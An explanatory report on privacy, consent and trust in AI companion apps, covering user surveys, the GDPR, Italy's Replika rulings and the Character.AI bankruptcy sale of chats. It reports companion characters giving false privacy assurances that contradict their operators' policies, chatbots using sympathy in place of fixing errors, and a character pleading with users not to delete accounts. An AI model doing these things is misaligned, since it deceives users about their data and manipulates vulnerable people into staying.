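Users can trust a character while distrusting the company that runs it, because the two kinds of trust rest on different expectations. Users trust a character not to mock them, gossip about them or lose patience. Learning that the company trains its models on chats gives them no reason to expect the character to do any of those things. A character's memory can even strengthen trust in the character while weakening trust in the company. In Imagining the Digital Future's *From the 2026 survey* (2026), a respondent explained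 trusting AI "because he's completely aware of who I am". Someone who distrusts the company would object to it having that knowledge.

Users can also lose trust in a character for reasons unrelated to data. For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 Americans who had found a chatbot empathetic. A few felt manipulated when a chatbot sympathised with their frustration instead of fixing its mistake, and one said this made them less open. The Reddit user with the unwanted memories also complained about the character's lack of empathy, although the operator had designed the memory feature and held the record.

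A chatbot's manner sometimes leads users to think better of its operator. One of Cao and colleagues' interviewees assumed that the makers of Flourish, a chatbot meant to be empathetic, would prioritize security, but expected that ChatGPT conversations might be read. An empathetic manner is not evidence of how a company stores chats. A company's size can also mislead people. Several of Chiu and Foote's interviewees had felt more at ease with small companies, such as those behind Replika and Character.AI, than with big technology firms. Some then wondered how stable a small company was and whether it could afford good security.

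People also confide in companions without trusting them very much. The Autonomy Institute's *Me Myself and AI* (2025) reports that two in five of the young people it surveyed had used a companion for emotional advice or therapeutic support, but only one in four trusted their companion "completely" or "quite a bit". Interviews with current users miss people whose distrust keeps them away. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of general AI assistants and found that distrust was the most common reason given for not using AI for companionship.

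### What users do next

Many people don't change their behaviour. Almost all the people Cao and colleagues interviewed shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic, and most took no steps to protect their privacy. The researchers didn't mention privacy when recruiting, so the interviewees' behaviour is probably more typical than that of the Reddit posters, although the interviewees mostly used general chatbots rather than companion apps.

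Users who do take precautions usually start with what they type. Some participants in these studies leave out photos or give false names, and some have made up their own rules. One of Chiu and Foote's interviewees says nothing about other people that would be upsetting to say to their faces. A few of Cao and colleagues' interviewees avoid voice conversations because it is easier to let things slip when speaking. Rules like these can't protect a message once the user has sent it. Another companion user told Chiu and Foote that people control what they say to the AI and not much beyond that.

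Deletion is the most familiar remedy afterwards. For *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support at least once a month, about three quarters of whom used ChatGPT. Among those asked about each, 46% had deleted conversations to remove something emotionally sensitive, and 25% had deleted an account. Only 14% had used a setting to opt out of training. Deletion does not always work as users expect. One person Ma and colleagues interviewed could clear the chat history only by deleting the character, and another kept getting promotional texts after closing her account.

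Some Reddit users recommend moving to another app, though one commenter joked that a post asking for recommendations was a disguised advert. A new app brings another operator and privacy policy, and perhaps another identity check, while the old chats remain with the first operator unless the user deletes them. Others suggest a local model, which runs on the user's own computer so that messages need never reach an operator. This is the most thorough solution, but it requires a capable computer and some technical skill. In Kwesi and colleagues' survey, only 4% of those asked had used local processing for an emotional conversation. Many didn't understand the term, and one person thought it meant continuing a chat on another device.

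Leaving is hard because the record that exposes the user is also the history of the relationship. Unlike someone who falls out with a human friend, a companion user must either delete a complete transcript, and with it much of what made the character familiar, or leave it with an operator they no longer trust. Moving the character elsewhere means rebuilding it from a description and old chats, and a different model may not sound the same. One Reddit user, who admitted to being "very addicted", still said that a demand for identity documents would be the last straw, but the study didn't follow up on whether the user left.

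People with few other confidants would find a chatbot hardest to give up, and a leak would hurt them most. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026) reports that some LGBTQ+ people valued being able to confide in chatbots privately because they had not yet come out. It traces both their trust and their distrust to a wish to avoid exposure.

### Does learning the terms change what people share?

Kwesi and colleagues came close to testing this. They described an imaginary chatbot with one privacy control at a time, and each participant rated four of nine controls. Compared with not having the control, participants judged how it would change their willingness to use the chatbot for emotional conversations and how protected they would feel. The table gives each control's odds of a higher rating relative to a button for deleting conversations. A figure below 1 means the control was rated lower than the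 delete button.

| Control | Willingness to use | Feeling of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a conversation | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Delete the account and its data | 1.07 | 1.11 |
| Anonymous chat | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Switch memory on or off | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Opt out of training | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Process messages on the device | 0.25 | 0.35 |

Participants rated an opt-out from training as the least protective of the nine controls, even though it gives users more control. Their written comments suggest this was partly because many had not considered, until they read about the switch, that a chatbot might train on their conversations by default. One feared that their words would turn up in other people's sessions "no matter what I do". Another 24 people understood the setting but resented a company profiting from their emotions without paying them. Confusion about how training works also lowered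 the ratings. The figures compare each control with deletion, so they don't show that an opt-out made people feel less safe than no control at all.

Privacy assurances can make people think a chatbot protects their privacy better, even when they can't check the claims. In *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots* (2026), by Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 768 students read about a fictional mental health chatbot that their university had supposedly introduced. Half also read a short statement that it would collect little personal information and protect what it held. They rated its privacy protection about 0.9 standard deviations higher than the other students did, a large effect for such a short statement. An operator's claim in an app store might work similarly.

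The specific terms also matter. In *Understanding People's Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*, Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg had 157 people each judge 12 descriptions of research projects in which volunteers would talk to a language model. People were less willing to take part when the data would be stored longer or more widely accessible. They were more willing when it would be used for training or personalisation, perhaps because this made the research seem more useful. People might judge a commercial companion differently.

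There is only thin evidence that users change their behaviour. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), participants used a chatbot with a built-in panel that helped them censor personal data. Seven said the experience had made them think more about privacy or become more careful. One said they now remove or fake personal details before sending a message. These changes are self-reported, and they involve editing messages rather than giving up the chatbot.

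Nobody appears to have run the most direct experiment, telling regular users of a companion app what its policy allows and then comparing their disclosures over several weeks with those of users who weren't told. The interviews and the Reddit posts suggest that, if told, a few users would leave, and more would keep talking but withhold identifying details.

### Ignorance, resignation or a considered trade?

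Many users don't know what the terms allow. DuckDuckGo's *Survey* (2026) reports that 53% of American adults didn't know, or weren't sure, that companies use chats for AI training, and that 58% were uncomfortable with it. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products, so the result suits its business. PPC Land's *DuckDuckGo survey finds 56% of AI enthusiasts confide secrets to chatbots* (2026) adds that the company surveyed 1,944 people and did not weight the results. Zou, who works for another commercial firm, similarly found in a separate sample that roughly 60% of AI users didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations, although more than 80% were concerned about how companies use the data.

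In Zou's data, people who knew their assistant's training policy used about a third of a protective tool more, out of five, than otherwise similar people who didn't. This modest difference suggests that ignorance of the terms is only part of the reason people don't protect themselves. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale added about a sixth of a tool. Zou concludes that knowledge matters more than concern, but the comparison is between the full difference in knowledge and a single step in concern. Going from the least to the most concerned would add about two thirds of a tool, twice the effect of knowledge. It is also unclear whether knowledge leads people to protect themselves, since people who already want to do so may look up the policy.

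Some people confide in AI even though they know about the privacy risks. One of Cao and colleagues' interviewees brought up privacy without being asked, worrying that companies train models on what people say. The same person had told ChatGPT about hard days at work and a difficult client.

Resignation explains part of this. In Kwesi and colleagues' survey, 59 of 354 participants (17%) believed no privacy control could really protect them. One wrote, "The only protection here is protecting your AI girlfriend from your wife." A Reddit commenter who had already handed over identity documents "well over a dozen times" thought doing so once more would make no difference. Such people may look indifferent because they do nothing, but they might well use a privacy control if they believed it worked.

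Other users do weigh the benefits against the risks. In the same survey, 26 people described a conflict between wanting privacy and wanting a chatbot that remembers them. One wanted to keep their secrets safe, but saw that they could not develop a relationship with a chatbot that forgot every conversation. Zou put prices on such preferences by having people choose between imaginary subscription plans. Participants would pay about $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out of their conversations, but only $2.97 to keep the conversations from being used for training. For highly sensitive tasks, the figures rose to $15.24 and $4.35. By that measure, many people may find it acceptable to let a free companion train on their chats, but they would be much less happy with human review, which companion operators commonly allow.

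*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) offers some evidence against the idea that users trade privacy for benefits. Of 300 American ChatGPT users, 82% considered chat data sensitive, and respondents rejected exchanging personal data for premium or personalised features. But the data in question were things like emails and search histories, so the refusal doesn't show that they would withhold their conversations.

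People may also worry less about privacy because they are absorbed in the app. Penn State's *Interactive apps, AI chatbots promote playfulness, reduce privacy concerns* describes an experiment in which 216 people signed up for a simulated fitness app. Interactive versions of the sign-up process made them more immersed in its playful side and less concerned about privacy. The effect might be stronger with a companion app, which is far more absorbing than a sign-up form, but this experiment didn't test one.

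These explanations can fit the same person at different times. Someone may start out not knowing the terms, learn about them from a policy notice, and stay because the character now matters more. But people can't make a considered trade without knowing what they are giving up, and according to Zou's figures, most users don't even know whether their chats train the model.

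## Is the consent users give informed?

Informed consent requires more than knowing the terms. Under the usual conditions, which come from medicine and research, the person asking must disclose whatever matters to the decision, and the person deciding must understand it. A patient who signs a form in a language she can't read, for example, has not given informed consent. The person deciding must also be competent to make that kind of decision and must choose voluntarily, without threats, manipulation or undue pressure. She must be able to withdraw later.

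The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), sets similar conditions. Article 4(11) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Under Article 7, a company must be able to prove that it obtained consent. It must keep the request separate from other matters, word it plainly, and make consent as easy to withdraw as to give. Consent is less likely to count as freely given if the company required people to allow processing that the service didn't need. Article 9 bans companies from processing sensitive data, including data about health and sex life, unless an exception applies. For a companion app, the obvious exception is explicit consent to a specified purpose.

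Tapping a button to create an account falls well short of the GDPR's standard for consent, because the user accepts the whole contract at once instead of agreeing specifically to the use of data about their health or sex life, or to model training. But the GDPR doesn't always require consent, so operators can often avoid this problem.

### When the operator doesn't need to ask

Consent is one of six legal grounds on which a company may process personal data. A contract is another, and it covers the processing needed to deliver the service someone signed up for. A company may also rely on its legitimate interests, unless the person's interests outweigh them. It must then let people object, but it doesn't have to ask them first.

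Luka, which operates Replika, had to explain its grounds to Italy's data protection authority in 2023. The regulator recorded the answers in its decision, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (Garante Privacy, 2025).

| What Luka did with messages | Ground it claimed | What this left to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Generated replies and ran the account | Contract | Stopping using the app |
| Used de-identified material to improve its model | Legitimate interests | Objecting |
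| Handled health, sex life and other sensitive subjects | Explicit consent, inferred from the user's choice to share | Withdrawing consent, or not mentioning them |

It is reasonable for a company to rely on its contract with the user as the legal ground for processing messages to produce replies. A user who sends a message wants an answer, so asking her to consent to the processing it requires would not give her a real choice. But when a company relies on a ground other than consent, the regulator judges whether the company needed the data or had a strong enough interest in it, rather than whether the user understood and freely agreed. The GDPR's transparency rules still require companies to tell people what they do with their data, whatever the ground. The ethical question also remains, because a user who would have refused to let Luka train on her messages has just as much reason to object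 when Luka chooses a ground that doesn't require asking her.

Luka told the regulator that it developed its models using users' reactions to individual replies, such as "love" or "offensive", their ratings of whole conversations, and snippets of chat that put these in context. It removed names, addresses and other identifiers, then shuffled the snippets. On this account, a user who taps "love" under a comforting reply may also be selecting part of the conversation for training. The tap is a clear affirmative action, but it could not have supplied any consent Luka needed for the training, because the user is responding to the character.

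The argument about sensitive data is the weakest of the three. Luka maintained that it did not collect such data, because users shared it spontaneously, and that doing so amounted to explicit consent. This is partly right, since a user who mentions her antidepressants does so voluntarily and plainly accepts that the character will respond. But she doesn't agree to every other use of the message, just as a patient who admits to a drinking problem hasn't agreed to appear in a textbook. Luka's current policy still relies on similar reasoning for health data.

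### The Italian case against Replika

In *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), the Italian regulator, Garante Privacy, used an emergency procedure to order Luka to stop processing the data of Replika's users in Italy. It had begun investigating after journalists reported on tests of the app. To open an account, users gave only a name, an email address and a gender, and the app did not block people who said they were underage. Luka's terms barred children under 13 and required a parent's permission for anyone under 18, while the app stores rated Replika for ages 17 and over. The regulator also found that it could hardly determine Luka's legal basis for processing data because the privacy policy disclosed so little. It ruled out a contract as the basis for processing children's data, because Italian law doesn't let children make contracts for services that take so much of their personal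 information.

Luka blocked access from Italy and started rewriting its documents. In June 2023 the regulator suspended the ban on condition that Luka, among other things, show people an updated privacy policy before they registered and ask for their date of birth. In a slower procedure, the regulator then examined how Luka had handled data on 2 February 2023, the day of the emergency order. Luka did not respond to the formal charges of February 2024 or ask for a hearing, so the regulator could weigh only the company's earlier letters against them.

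The table compares what Garante Privacy found for that day with what it found when it decided the case in April 2025.

| Issue | February 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | General grounds, not tied to particular uses, and none for model development | A ground for each activity |
| Minimum age in the policy | A warning to under-13s only | Clearly adults only |
| Language | English only | Still English only |
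| How long Luka kept data | No period or criteria | Still none |
| Transfers to the United States | Misleading | Possibly still misleading |
| Age checks | None | Easy to get round |

The regulator ordered Luka to correct the remaining faults within 30 days. It also fined the company €5 million, according to Garante Privacy's press release *AI*. Luka's current policy gives specific retention periods, as the order required.

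In its 2022 policy, Luka told users that by using Replika they consented to the transfer of their information to the United States. It later told the regulator that it stored the data on Amazon's servers there, but made no "transfer" in the legal sense because it collected the data directly from users. The regulator treated the statement in the policy as misleading, but it may have been one of the policy's more useful lines for ordinary Italian users, whose messages did end up in the United States.

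The decision settles less about consent than the size of the fine suggests. The regulator found that Luka had failed to identify its legal grounds in time, not that those grounds were wrong. It left open whether a contract can justify the chats and whether legitimate interests can justify the training. It also started a separate investigation, asking Luka which kinds of data it used to train the model and whether it anonymised them. Article 9, on sensitive data, appears in the emergency order but not among the final infringements, so the regulator never ruled on whether telling a character something intimate counts as explicit consent.

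Luka's appeal is pending, according to a note on the published decision. OpenAI challenged another of the regulator's fines, for €15 million, before the Tribunale di Roma (2026), and PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) reports that the court has since annulled it almost entirely on a procedural point that matters for cross-border cases. Luka had also raised a cross-border objection, arguing that the Dutch authority should have led the case because Luka had staff in the Netherlands who took part in decisions about data. The Italian regulator rejected this because Luka had neither named the Dutch company nor documented its existence. The OpenAI ruling may encourage Luka to press procedural arguments, but it doesn't undermine the findings about Luka's privacy policy.

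In July 2026 the same regulator fined Character.AI's operator €158,000. Radiocor's *AI* lists deficient privacy information, a late assessment of the risks to users, and weaknesses in age checks and the protection of minors. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Italy* (2026), the operator breached GDPR articles on transparency, planning and accountability, but none on consent or sensitive data. Neither fine therefore shows what valid consent to a companion app would look like.

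### What operators disclose

Operators come closest to meeting the disclosure condition, since they do publish documents. Zhan and colleagues found that users of all six romance platforms could reach them through the app's menus. Keeping up with changes is harder. The operators of Xingye and Zhumengdao promise to tell users about major changes, usually with a message or banner in the app, but several operators treat continued use as agreement to new terms. Only Grok's operator keeps an archive of old terms, so on the other platforms, someone who joined two years ago usually can't compare the terms she accepted with those that now apply to her messages.

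Continued use is also a poor sign of consent. Under the GDPR, silence and inactivity don't count as consent, because a person may do nothing for many reasons, including not having noticed the terms. A companion app user who returns every evening is active, but she returns to talk to the character, and would do so whether she had accepted the new terms or never seen them.

### Whether users can understand it

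Mishevska and colleagues, who audited the AI boyfriend apps, also measured how hard the privacy policies were to read. They used two standard formulas, which count the length of sentences and words:

Flesch–Kincaid grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Flesch reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

The policies averaged a grade level of 11.85 and a reading ease score of 40.92, which puts them at the end of high school or the start of college. Each grade level corresponds roughly to a year of American schooling. A higher reading ease score means an easier text, and plain English usually scores above 60.

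Both formulas use the same two ratios, so solving them together with the average scores gives about 17 words per sentence and 1.75 syllables per word. Seventeen words is not long for a sentence, so the policies are hard to read mainly because of their vocabulary. Cutting the average sentence to 12 words would lower the grade by only about two years.

Replika's July 2022 policy provides a worked example, since Garante Privacy quotes its paragraph on children in full. The paragraph has 103 words, 4 sentences and 172 syllables, or 25.75 words per sentence and 1.67 syllables per word. Its grade is therefore:

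0.39 × 25.75 + 11.8 × 1.67 − 15.59 ≈ 14.2

The policy is written at the level of a second-year college student. Its reading ease is 39.4, close to the average for the boyfriend apps. The sentence in which users "consent" to the transfer of their data to America is much harder to read. It has 48 words and a grade level of 22.6, equivalent to more than 22 years of schooling.

At 240 words a minute, an ordinary reading speed for adults, the paragraph on children takes about 26 seconds. A full 5,000-word policy would take about 21 minutes, and the terms of service would add to that. Legal prose probably takes longer, particularly for readers who want to know what the clauses mean for them. Someone setting up a character on a whim is unlikely to spend that time.

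The formulas can't detect the worst fault in Replika's paragraph. Luka asked children under 13 not to submit personal data, although it later told the regulator that Replika was only for adults. A parent who understood every word would reasonably have concluded that a 15-year-old could use it. The formulas also don't measure how much information a text gives the reader. "We may share your data with partners" scores a grade of 2.3 but leaves out who the partners are, what they receive and why. The grade level was also irrelevant for Italians who couldn't read English.

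Mishevska and colleagues suggest that difficult privacy policies may lead people to ask the character instead. This would be troubling, because the characters contradicted the policy in about 11 of 16 replies. The study tested apps, not users, so how many people rely on those replies is unknown.

### Freedom, competence and the way out

At sign-up, people are about as free to refuse a companion app as they can be, because nobody needs a particular one and hundreds compete for users. Yet they often have to accept all of an app's terms or not use it. Users of Nomi, Replika and Xingye, for example, could not refuse to let the apps train on their data. If an operator relied on consent under the GDPR for this training, the lack of choice would count against it under Article 7, because an app can answer a message without training on it.

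Pressure on users tends to come later. Piispanen and colleagues cite research that distinguishes trust in Replika based on practical matters, such as information security, from trust based on feeling accepted without judgement. The second kind can grow without the user learning anything new about the company. Some operators add to the pressure, as Replika's does by showing a reproachful character on its account deletion page. The character's plea isn't a threat, but the company that designed the software benefits if the user stays.

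Adults' competence to consent is rarely in doubt. Lonely people, grieving people and people in love sign leases and marry, and hardly anyone thinks their state of mind cancels the agreement. The Italian regulator worried about emotionally fragile users, and noted that Luka advertised Replika as a way to calm anxiety and improve mood. An app advertised this way will attract more people at a low point than a weather app does. That is a good reason to demand clearer terms and stronger safeguards, but declaring those users unfit to decide would insult them without protecting their data.

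Article 8 of the GDPR lets children consent to an online service's use of their personal data from the age of 16, but countries can lower this to as young as 13, and Italy has chosen 14. Below that age, a parent must give or authorise the consent. Garante Privacy found that Luka had not breached the rules on children's consent, because it did not offer Replika to minors and so did not need a legal ground for data it was not supposed to have. The regulator penalised Luka for the missing age checks instead. When it tested the newer checks in 2025, a user could register as an adult, change the date of birth to a child's and carry on. Users who failed the check had to wait 24 hours, but they could avoid this by opening a private browsing window. A 13-year-old in Italy who lied about her age would therefore have given no valid consent and received little protection. Luka's defence would not help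 an operator that admits minors, as Character.AI's operator did.

How easily users can withdraw consent, the last condition, depends on the platform. Grok has a switch in the settings, which is nearly as easy to use as the tap that let users in, but Zhumengdao's users have the much greater trouble of writing to the company. People also need to know what data a company holds before they can sensibly ask for it back. One of Piispanen's team sent Luka a request that went unanswered, which suggests that finding out can be slow.

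Under Article 7 of the GDPR, withdrawing consent, even promptly, does not make earlier processing unlawful. Deleting a conversation also does not remove what a model has already learned from it, and regulators have seldom forced companies to delete the model itself.

### The argument from attachment

Some of these weaknesses are specific to companions, and together they form an argument that accepting the terms can't amount to informed consent. Zhan and colleagues point towards it when they call for consent mechanisms that account for emotional dependency and irreversible training. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

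1. Users accept the terms before they form any attachment, when they cannot foresee what they will disclose.
2. Once they are disclosing, the character often contradicts the terms.
3. By the time they learn what the terms allow, dependence has made refusal costly.
4. Operators cannot easily undo training on what users have already written.
5. People give informed consent only if they can roughly foresee what they are agreeing to, nobody misleads them about it, and they can refuse or withdraw at a bearable cost.
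6. So acceptance at sign-up is not informed consent to the secondary use of intimate conversations.

The conclusion covers only secondary use, such as training and marketing, because anyone who sends a message knows that a computer has to process it to reply. The argument doesn't need all four of its factual claims. Under step 5, consent fails if any one of its requirements fails, so a critic has to answer every claim or reject step 5.

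One objection is that adults are free to accept a bad bargain. People buy lottery tickets and stay with unkind partners, and a state that voided every unwise agreement would leave them very little freedom. The woman who told Ma and colleagues that she put her AI partner before privacy had made a decision, and denying that would be condescending. People can even choose not to hear the details. A surgeon, for example, may respect a patient's wish not to be told about the risks.

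This reply works for people who know the terms of the bargain, or who know there is a bargain and choose not to look at the terms. Most of the AI users Zou surveyed didn't know whether their chats trained the model, so many people have not made that choice. Similarly, a patient who declines to hear the details of a treatment knows that there are risks to hear about. People who are free to make a bad bargain still have no duty to honour one that the other side misdescribed. If the character told the user that nobody else would see her photo, the operator can hardly cite her autonomy in its defence.

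Another objection is that no online consent meets the ideal of informed consent. People don't read the terms of their bank, maps or email, and many of those terms are as hard to read as a companion app's. If this invalidates consent, it invalidates nearly all consent online, so it gives no reason to single out companion apps.

The objection defeats any case that rests on readability alone, because a reading grade of 11.85 is not unusual. It is weaker against the argument from attachment, because a banking app doesn't promise to keep a secret or become harder to leave as the customer grows fonder of it. The difference is one of degree, since leaving a social network can also mean losing touch with friends. If online consent generally fails, that may be a reason to limit what companies can do with data regardless of what people have accepted, rather than a reason to treat a tap as sufficient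 consent.

The best-supported reply is that many users are already suspicious of the terms. Chiu and Foote's interviewees, for example, doubted the company while trusting the companion. Such users are not naive, and the argument shouldn't be worded as if they were.

But suspicion doesn't give users the information they need. A user who assumes that companies do whatever they like can't distinguish Luka, which promises not to use conversations for advertising, from an operator that makes no such promise. She may withhold things she could safely share, or give up on settings that would work. Others are resigned, like the people in Kwesi and colleagues' survey who thought no privacy control could protect them, and it would be strange to treat their pessimism as consent.

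The premise about timing holds up best against these replies. Most of the people Ma and colleagues interviewed never set out to date an AI, so they could hardly have foreseen at sign-up what they would later say. People also choose a therapist before they know what they will confide, but a therapist's duty of confidentiality covers whatever comes up later, while an operator's permission to reuse messages usually applies equally to jokes and confessions. A user who learns the terms and keeps using the app has given something closer to consent for what she writes from then on, but this doesn't resolve the problem with the messages she had already sent.

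The character does contradict the terms in the apps that researchers have tested, but this undermines consent only for users who ask it about privacy and believe the answer. Nobody knows how many users do. At least one of Ma and colleagues' interviewees sent a photo after getting such an answer, so the contradiction undermined her consent.

The premise that users are dependent on these apps needs the most qualification. Many people use them for a game or some company and could easily leave. For the others, the difficulty of leaving doesn't by itself make staying involuntary. People also stay in jobs because quitting would be expensive, and they still count as having chosen them. The premise is stronger when the operator has deliberately made leaving harder, for example by making the character plead with the user to stay. An operator that does this can't fairly cite the user's staying as proof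 that she accepts its terms.

That leaves the training that can't be undone. If the operator anonymised the text effectively, a user who changes her mind may have lost little, although she may still resent that a company used her story. If it trained on the raw messages, the loss is more serious, because some models can reproduce passages they were trained on. Either way, it matters a great deal when the operator asks for consent. A user who objects after a year can stop training on her later conversations, but the first year, in which she may have told the character most, has already been used.

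## What happened to users' chats when Character.AI went bankrupt?

Operators commonly reserve the right to pass users' data to whoever buys the business, and Nomi's licence covers a sale of the service. Such clauses can become important when a company fails. On 12 October 2026, Character Technologies, which operates Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware (case number 26-11603). Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it deals with its debts, often by selling what it owns. According to KQED, chief executive Colin Adams blamed legal costs, difficulty making a profit and investors' worries about lawsuits. He also told the court that 46 states and territories were investigating the company.

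Character Technologies planned to sell or license nearly everything it owned. Its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) describes a sale "free and clear" of earlier claims, which generally means the buyer doesn't take on the seller's debts. Disney made the opening offer, $20 million for a perpetual, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's technology. The offer didn't include the app or the chats, so they needed a different buyer.

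Within two days, on 14 October, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia filed a notice with nine conditions for any buyer, as Rijo reports in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (2026). They wanted effective age checks and the removal of characters posing as therapists, doctors or lawyers. A buyer would be allowed to train models on chats only as far as users had consented, and an advertising opt-out would have to apply to a person's whole account instead of a single device. The states did not object to a sale at that stage, but they reserved the right to do so later.

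### When a bankrupt company may sell personal data

The American rules on selling customer data in bankruptcy grew out of the failure of Toysmart.com, an online toy retailer in which Disney held a majority stake. Toysmart closed in 2000 and put its customer list up for sale, including children's names and birthdays, although its privacy policy had promised never to share customers' information with third parties. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued, then agreed to a settlement under which Toysmart could sell the list only along with the whole website, to a buyer in a related business that would keep to the old policy. Dozens of states considered the settlement too lenient, and the judge declined to approve it. A Disney subsidiary eventually paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed.

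In 2005 Congress added a rule for such cases to section 363(b)(1) of the Bankruptcy Code. A court applies it in steps:

1. It asks whether the company had a policy, disclosed to customers and in force on the day of the bankruptcy filing, that prohibited transferring their personally identifiable information to outsiders. If there was no such policy, this rule doesn't restrict the sale.
2. If there was one, the company may sell the data in a way that is consistent with the policy.
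3. A sale that is inconsistent with the policy needs the court's approval. A consumer privacy ombudsman must be in place and the court must hold a hearing. The judge must then weigh the circumstances and find that nobody has shown the sale would break other laws.

Under Section 332, the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, appoints an independent ombudsman at least seven days before the hearing. The ombudsman advises the judge on how much privacy consumers could lose or gain and on ways to reduce the losses, but cannot veto a sale.

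The rule covers less than its wording might suggest to a companion user. The Bankruptcy Code defines personally identifiable information as details such as a name, email address or phone number that someone gave to get a service, plus other information that would identify the person when combined with them. A chat stored under an email address may well qualify, but a chat without the account details might not, even if the writer's town, job and illness identify her. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology makes this point about identification in Smalley's *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (2026).

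### What Character.AI's users heard and read

On 27 October, the US Trustee asked the court to appoint an ombudsman, and Character Technologies replied the same day. Whether the law required one depended on what the company had told its users, and it had told them several different things.

| Where a user would meet it | What it told her | What it implies for a sale |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy policy, on selling data | "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration" | No sale |
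| Privacy policy, on business transfers | The company "may disclose certain information" in a merger, acquisition or sale of assets | A sale is allowed |
| A therapist character | What she shares "stays just between you and me" | No disclosure to anyone |
| A character the US Trustee quoted | It will share nothing "unless you give the okay" | Only with her permission |
| The company's bankruptcy announcement | Her data "continues to be protected under our Privacy Policy" | Depends on the policy |

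The therapist's line comes from the consumer groups' test. The wording of the transfer clause comes from a version of the policy dated August 2025, which the anoni.net community quotes in *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

Character Technologies argued that the privacy policy in force on the filing date permitted the transfer, so the law did not require an ombudsman. It also said it was short of cash and could not support a much longer process, but would accept an ombudsman "under appropriate circumstances". The US Trustee called the policy "ambiguous".

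The states replied most fully in the objection they filed in November, by which time 41 states and the District of Columbia had joined. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) summarises their argument that the company had told consumers it would not sell their information, and that bankruptcy doesn't free a company from laws that protect sensitive data. For example, federal law requires a parent's verified consent before a company shares the personal information of a child under 13. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, quotes the states' broader claim that state law bars the sale of users' personal information, particularly chats that are sensitive or that users wrote as minors.

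On the policy alone, Character Technologies seems to have the better argument. Its clause on business transfers specifically covers this situation, so it would probably prevail over the general promise not to sell. California's privacy law also excludes transfers in a merger or bankruptcy from its definition of a sale, provided that the buyer uses the data lawfully. A buyer that wants to depart materially from the promises made to users must notify them first. But a policy that reassures users in one place and permits the transfer in another is at best confusing, which could count against the company. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, maintains that the sale is illegal under both state and federal law.

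The characters' promises may not count under section 363. The statute refers to a "policy" that the company discloses, and a sentence that a language model makes up in a chat is hard to describe as one. A lawyer could reply that the company's own product told the user that her messages would not be shared, and that she had no reason to look for another answer. That argument would probably fail under section 363, but it fits deception law much better.

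The policy's date also matters because the statute applies to the version in force on the filing date, so a failing company could in principle add a transfer clause a few weeks before it files. Character Technologies updated its policy on 1 July 2026, while it was "actively seeking to sell its assets", in the US Trustee's words. The US Trustee wanted the company to show whether earlier versions had disclosed that a sale could transfer personal data, and how it had told users about changes. The August 2025 version suggests that the company already had a transfer clause, but someone who confided in a character in 2023 may have accepted different terms.

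### From a $10 million bid to the auction

At a hearing on 30 October, Judge Brendan Shannon encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one. The court approved the rules for the auction on 4 November. The next day the company filed a 48-page model contract for buyers of anything outside Disney's licence. The contract contained none of the states' nine conditions, according to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026). It offered the assets "as is" and didn't count investigations by attorneys general among the problems that could let a buyer back out. Any protection for users would therefore have to come from elsewhere, such as the court's order approving the sale.

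On 14 November the company named its opening bidder for the platform, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had been formed in Delaware the day before. It offered to pay $10 million in cash and take on some of the company's liabilities. If another bidder won, it would receive a $350,000 "break-up fee", a common way to compensate an opening bidder. The deal depended on a court order transferring the chats without further consent from users (Rijo, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, 2026).

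Nguyen (2026) reports in *Keeping Kids Safe* that the court ordered the appointment of an ombudsman after pressure from the states. On 18 November, the US Trustee appointed Lucy L. Thomson, a data privacy expert, 15 days before the date then set for the sale hearing.

Two days later, by the court's docket, the 42 attorneys general filed their objection. They asked the court to reject the opening bidder, its fee and the proposed terms, and they made several allegations about the deal:

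- The contract would not oblige the buyer to follow Character.AI's privacy policy, to honour requests for deletion or to limit what it did with the data.
- The buyer could later hand the data to an affiliate or a new owner, and would not have to inform anyone.
- Bidders had received information about the app's safety failures that the court had not.
- The only employee the buyer had to hire was Character Technologies' top lawyer, although the company had told the court that the bidder had no ties to it.

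Saubestre had told Smalley in October that the old policy would bind a new owner unless consumers agreed to a change. After reading the contract, the states concluded the opposite. Both could be right if the law would bind a buyer even though the contract does not, but users would then depend on a regulator or a court to enforce the law. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center called bankruptcy a way to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge", in a remark reprinted in EPIC's *AI Weekly*. Her remark roughly describes this contract as the states read it, but it overstates what the law allows, since the US Trustee, the states and an ombudsman all intervened here.

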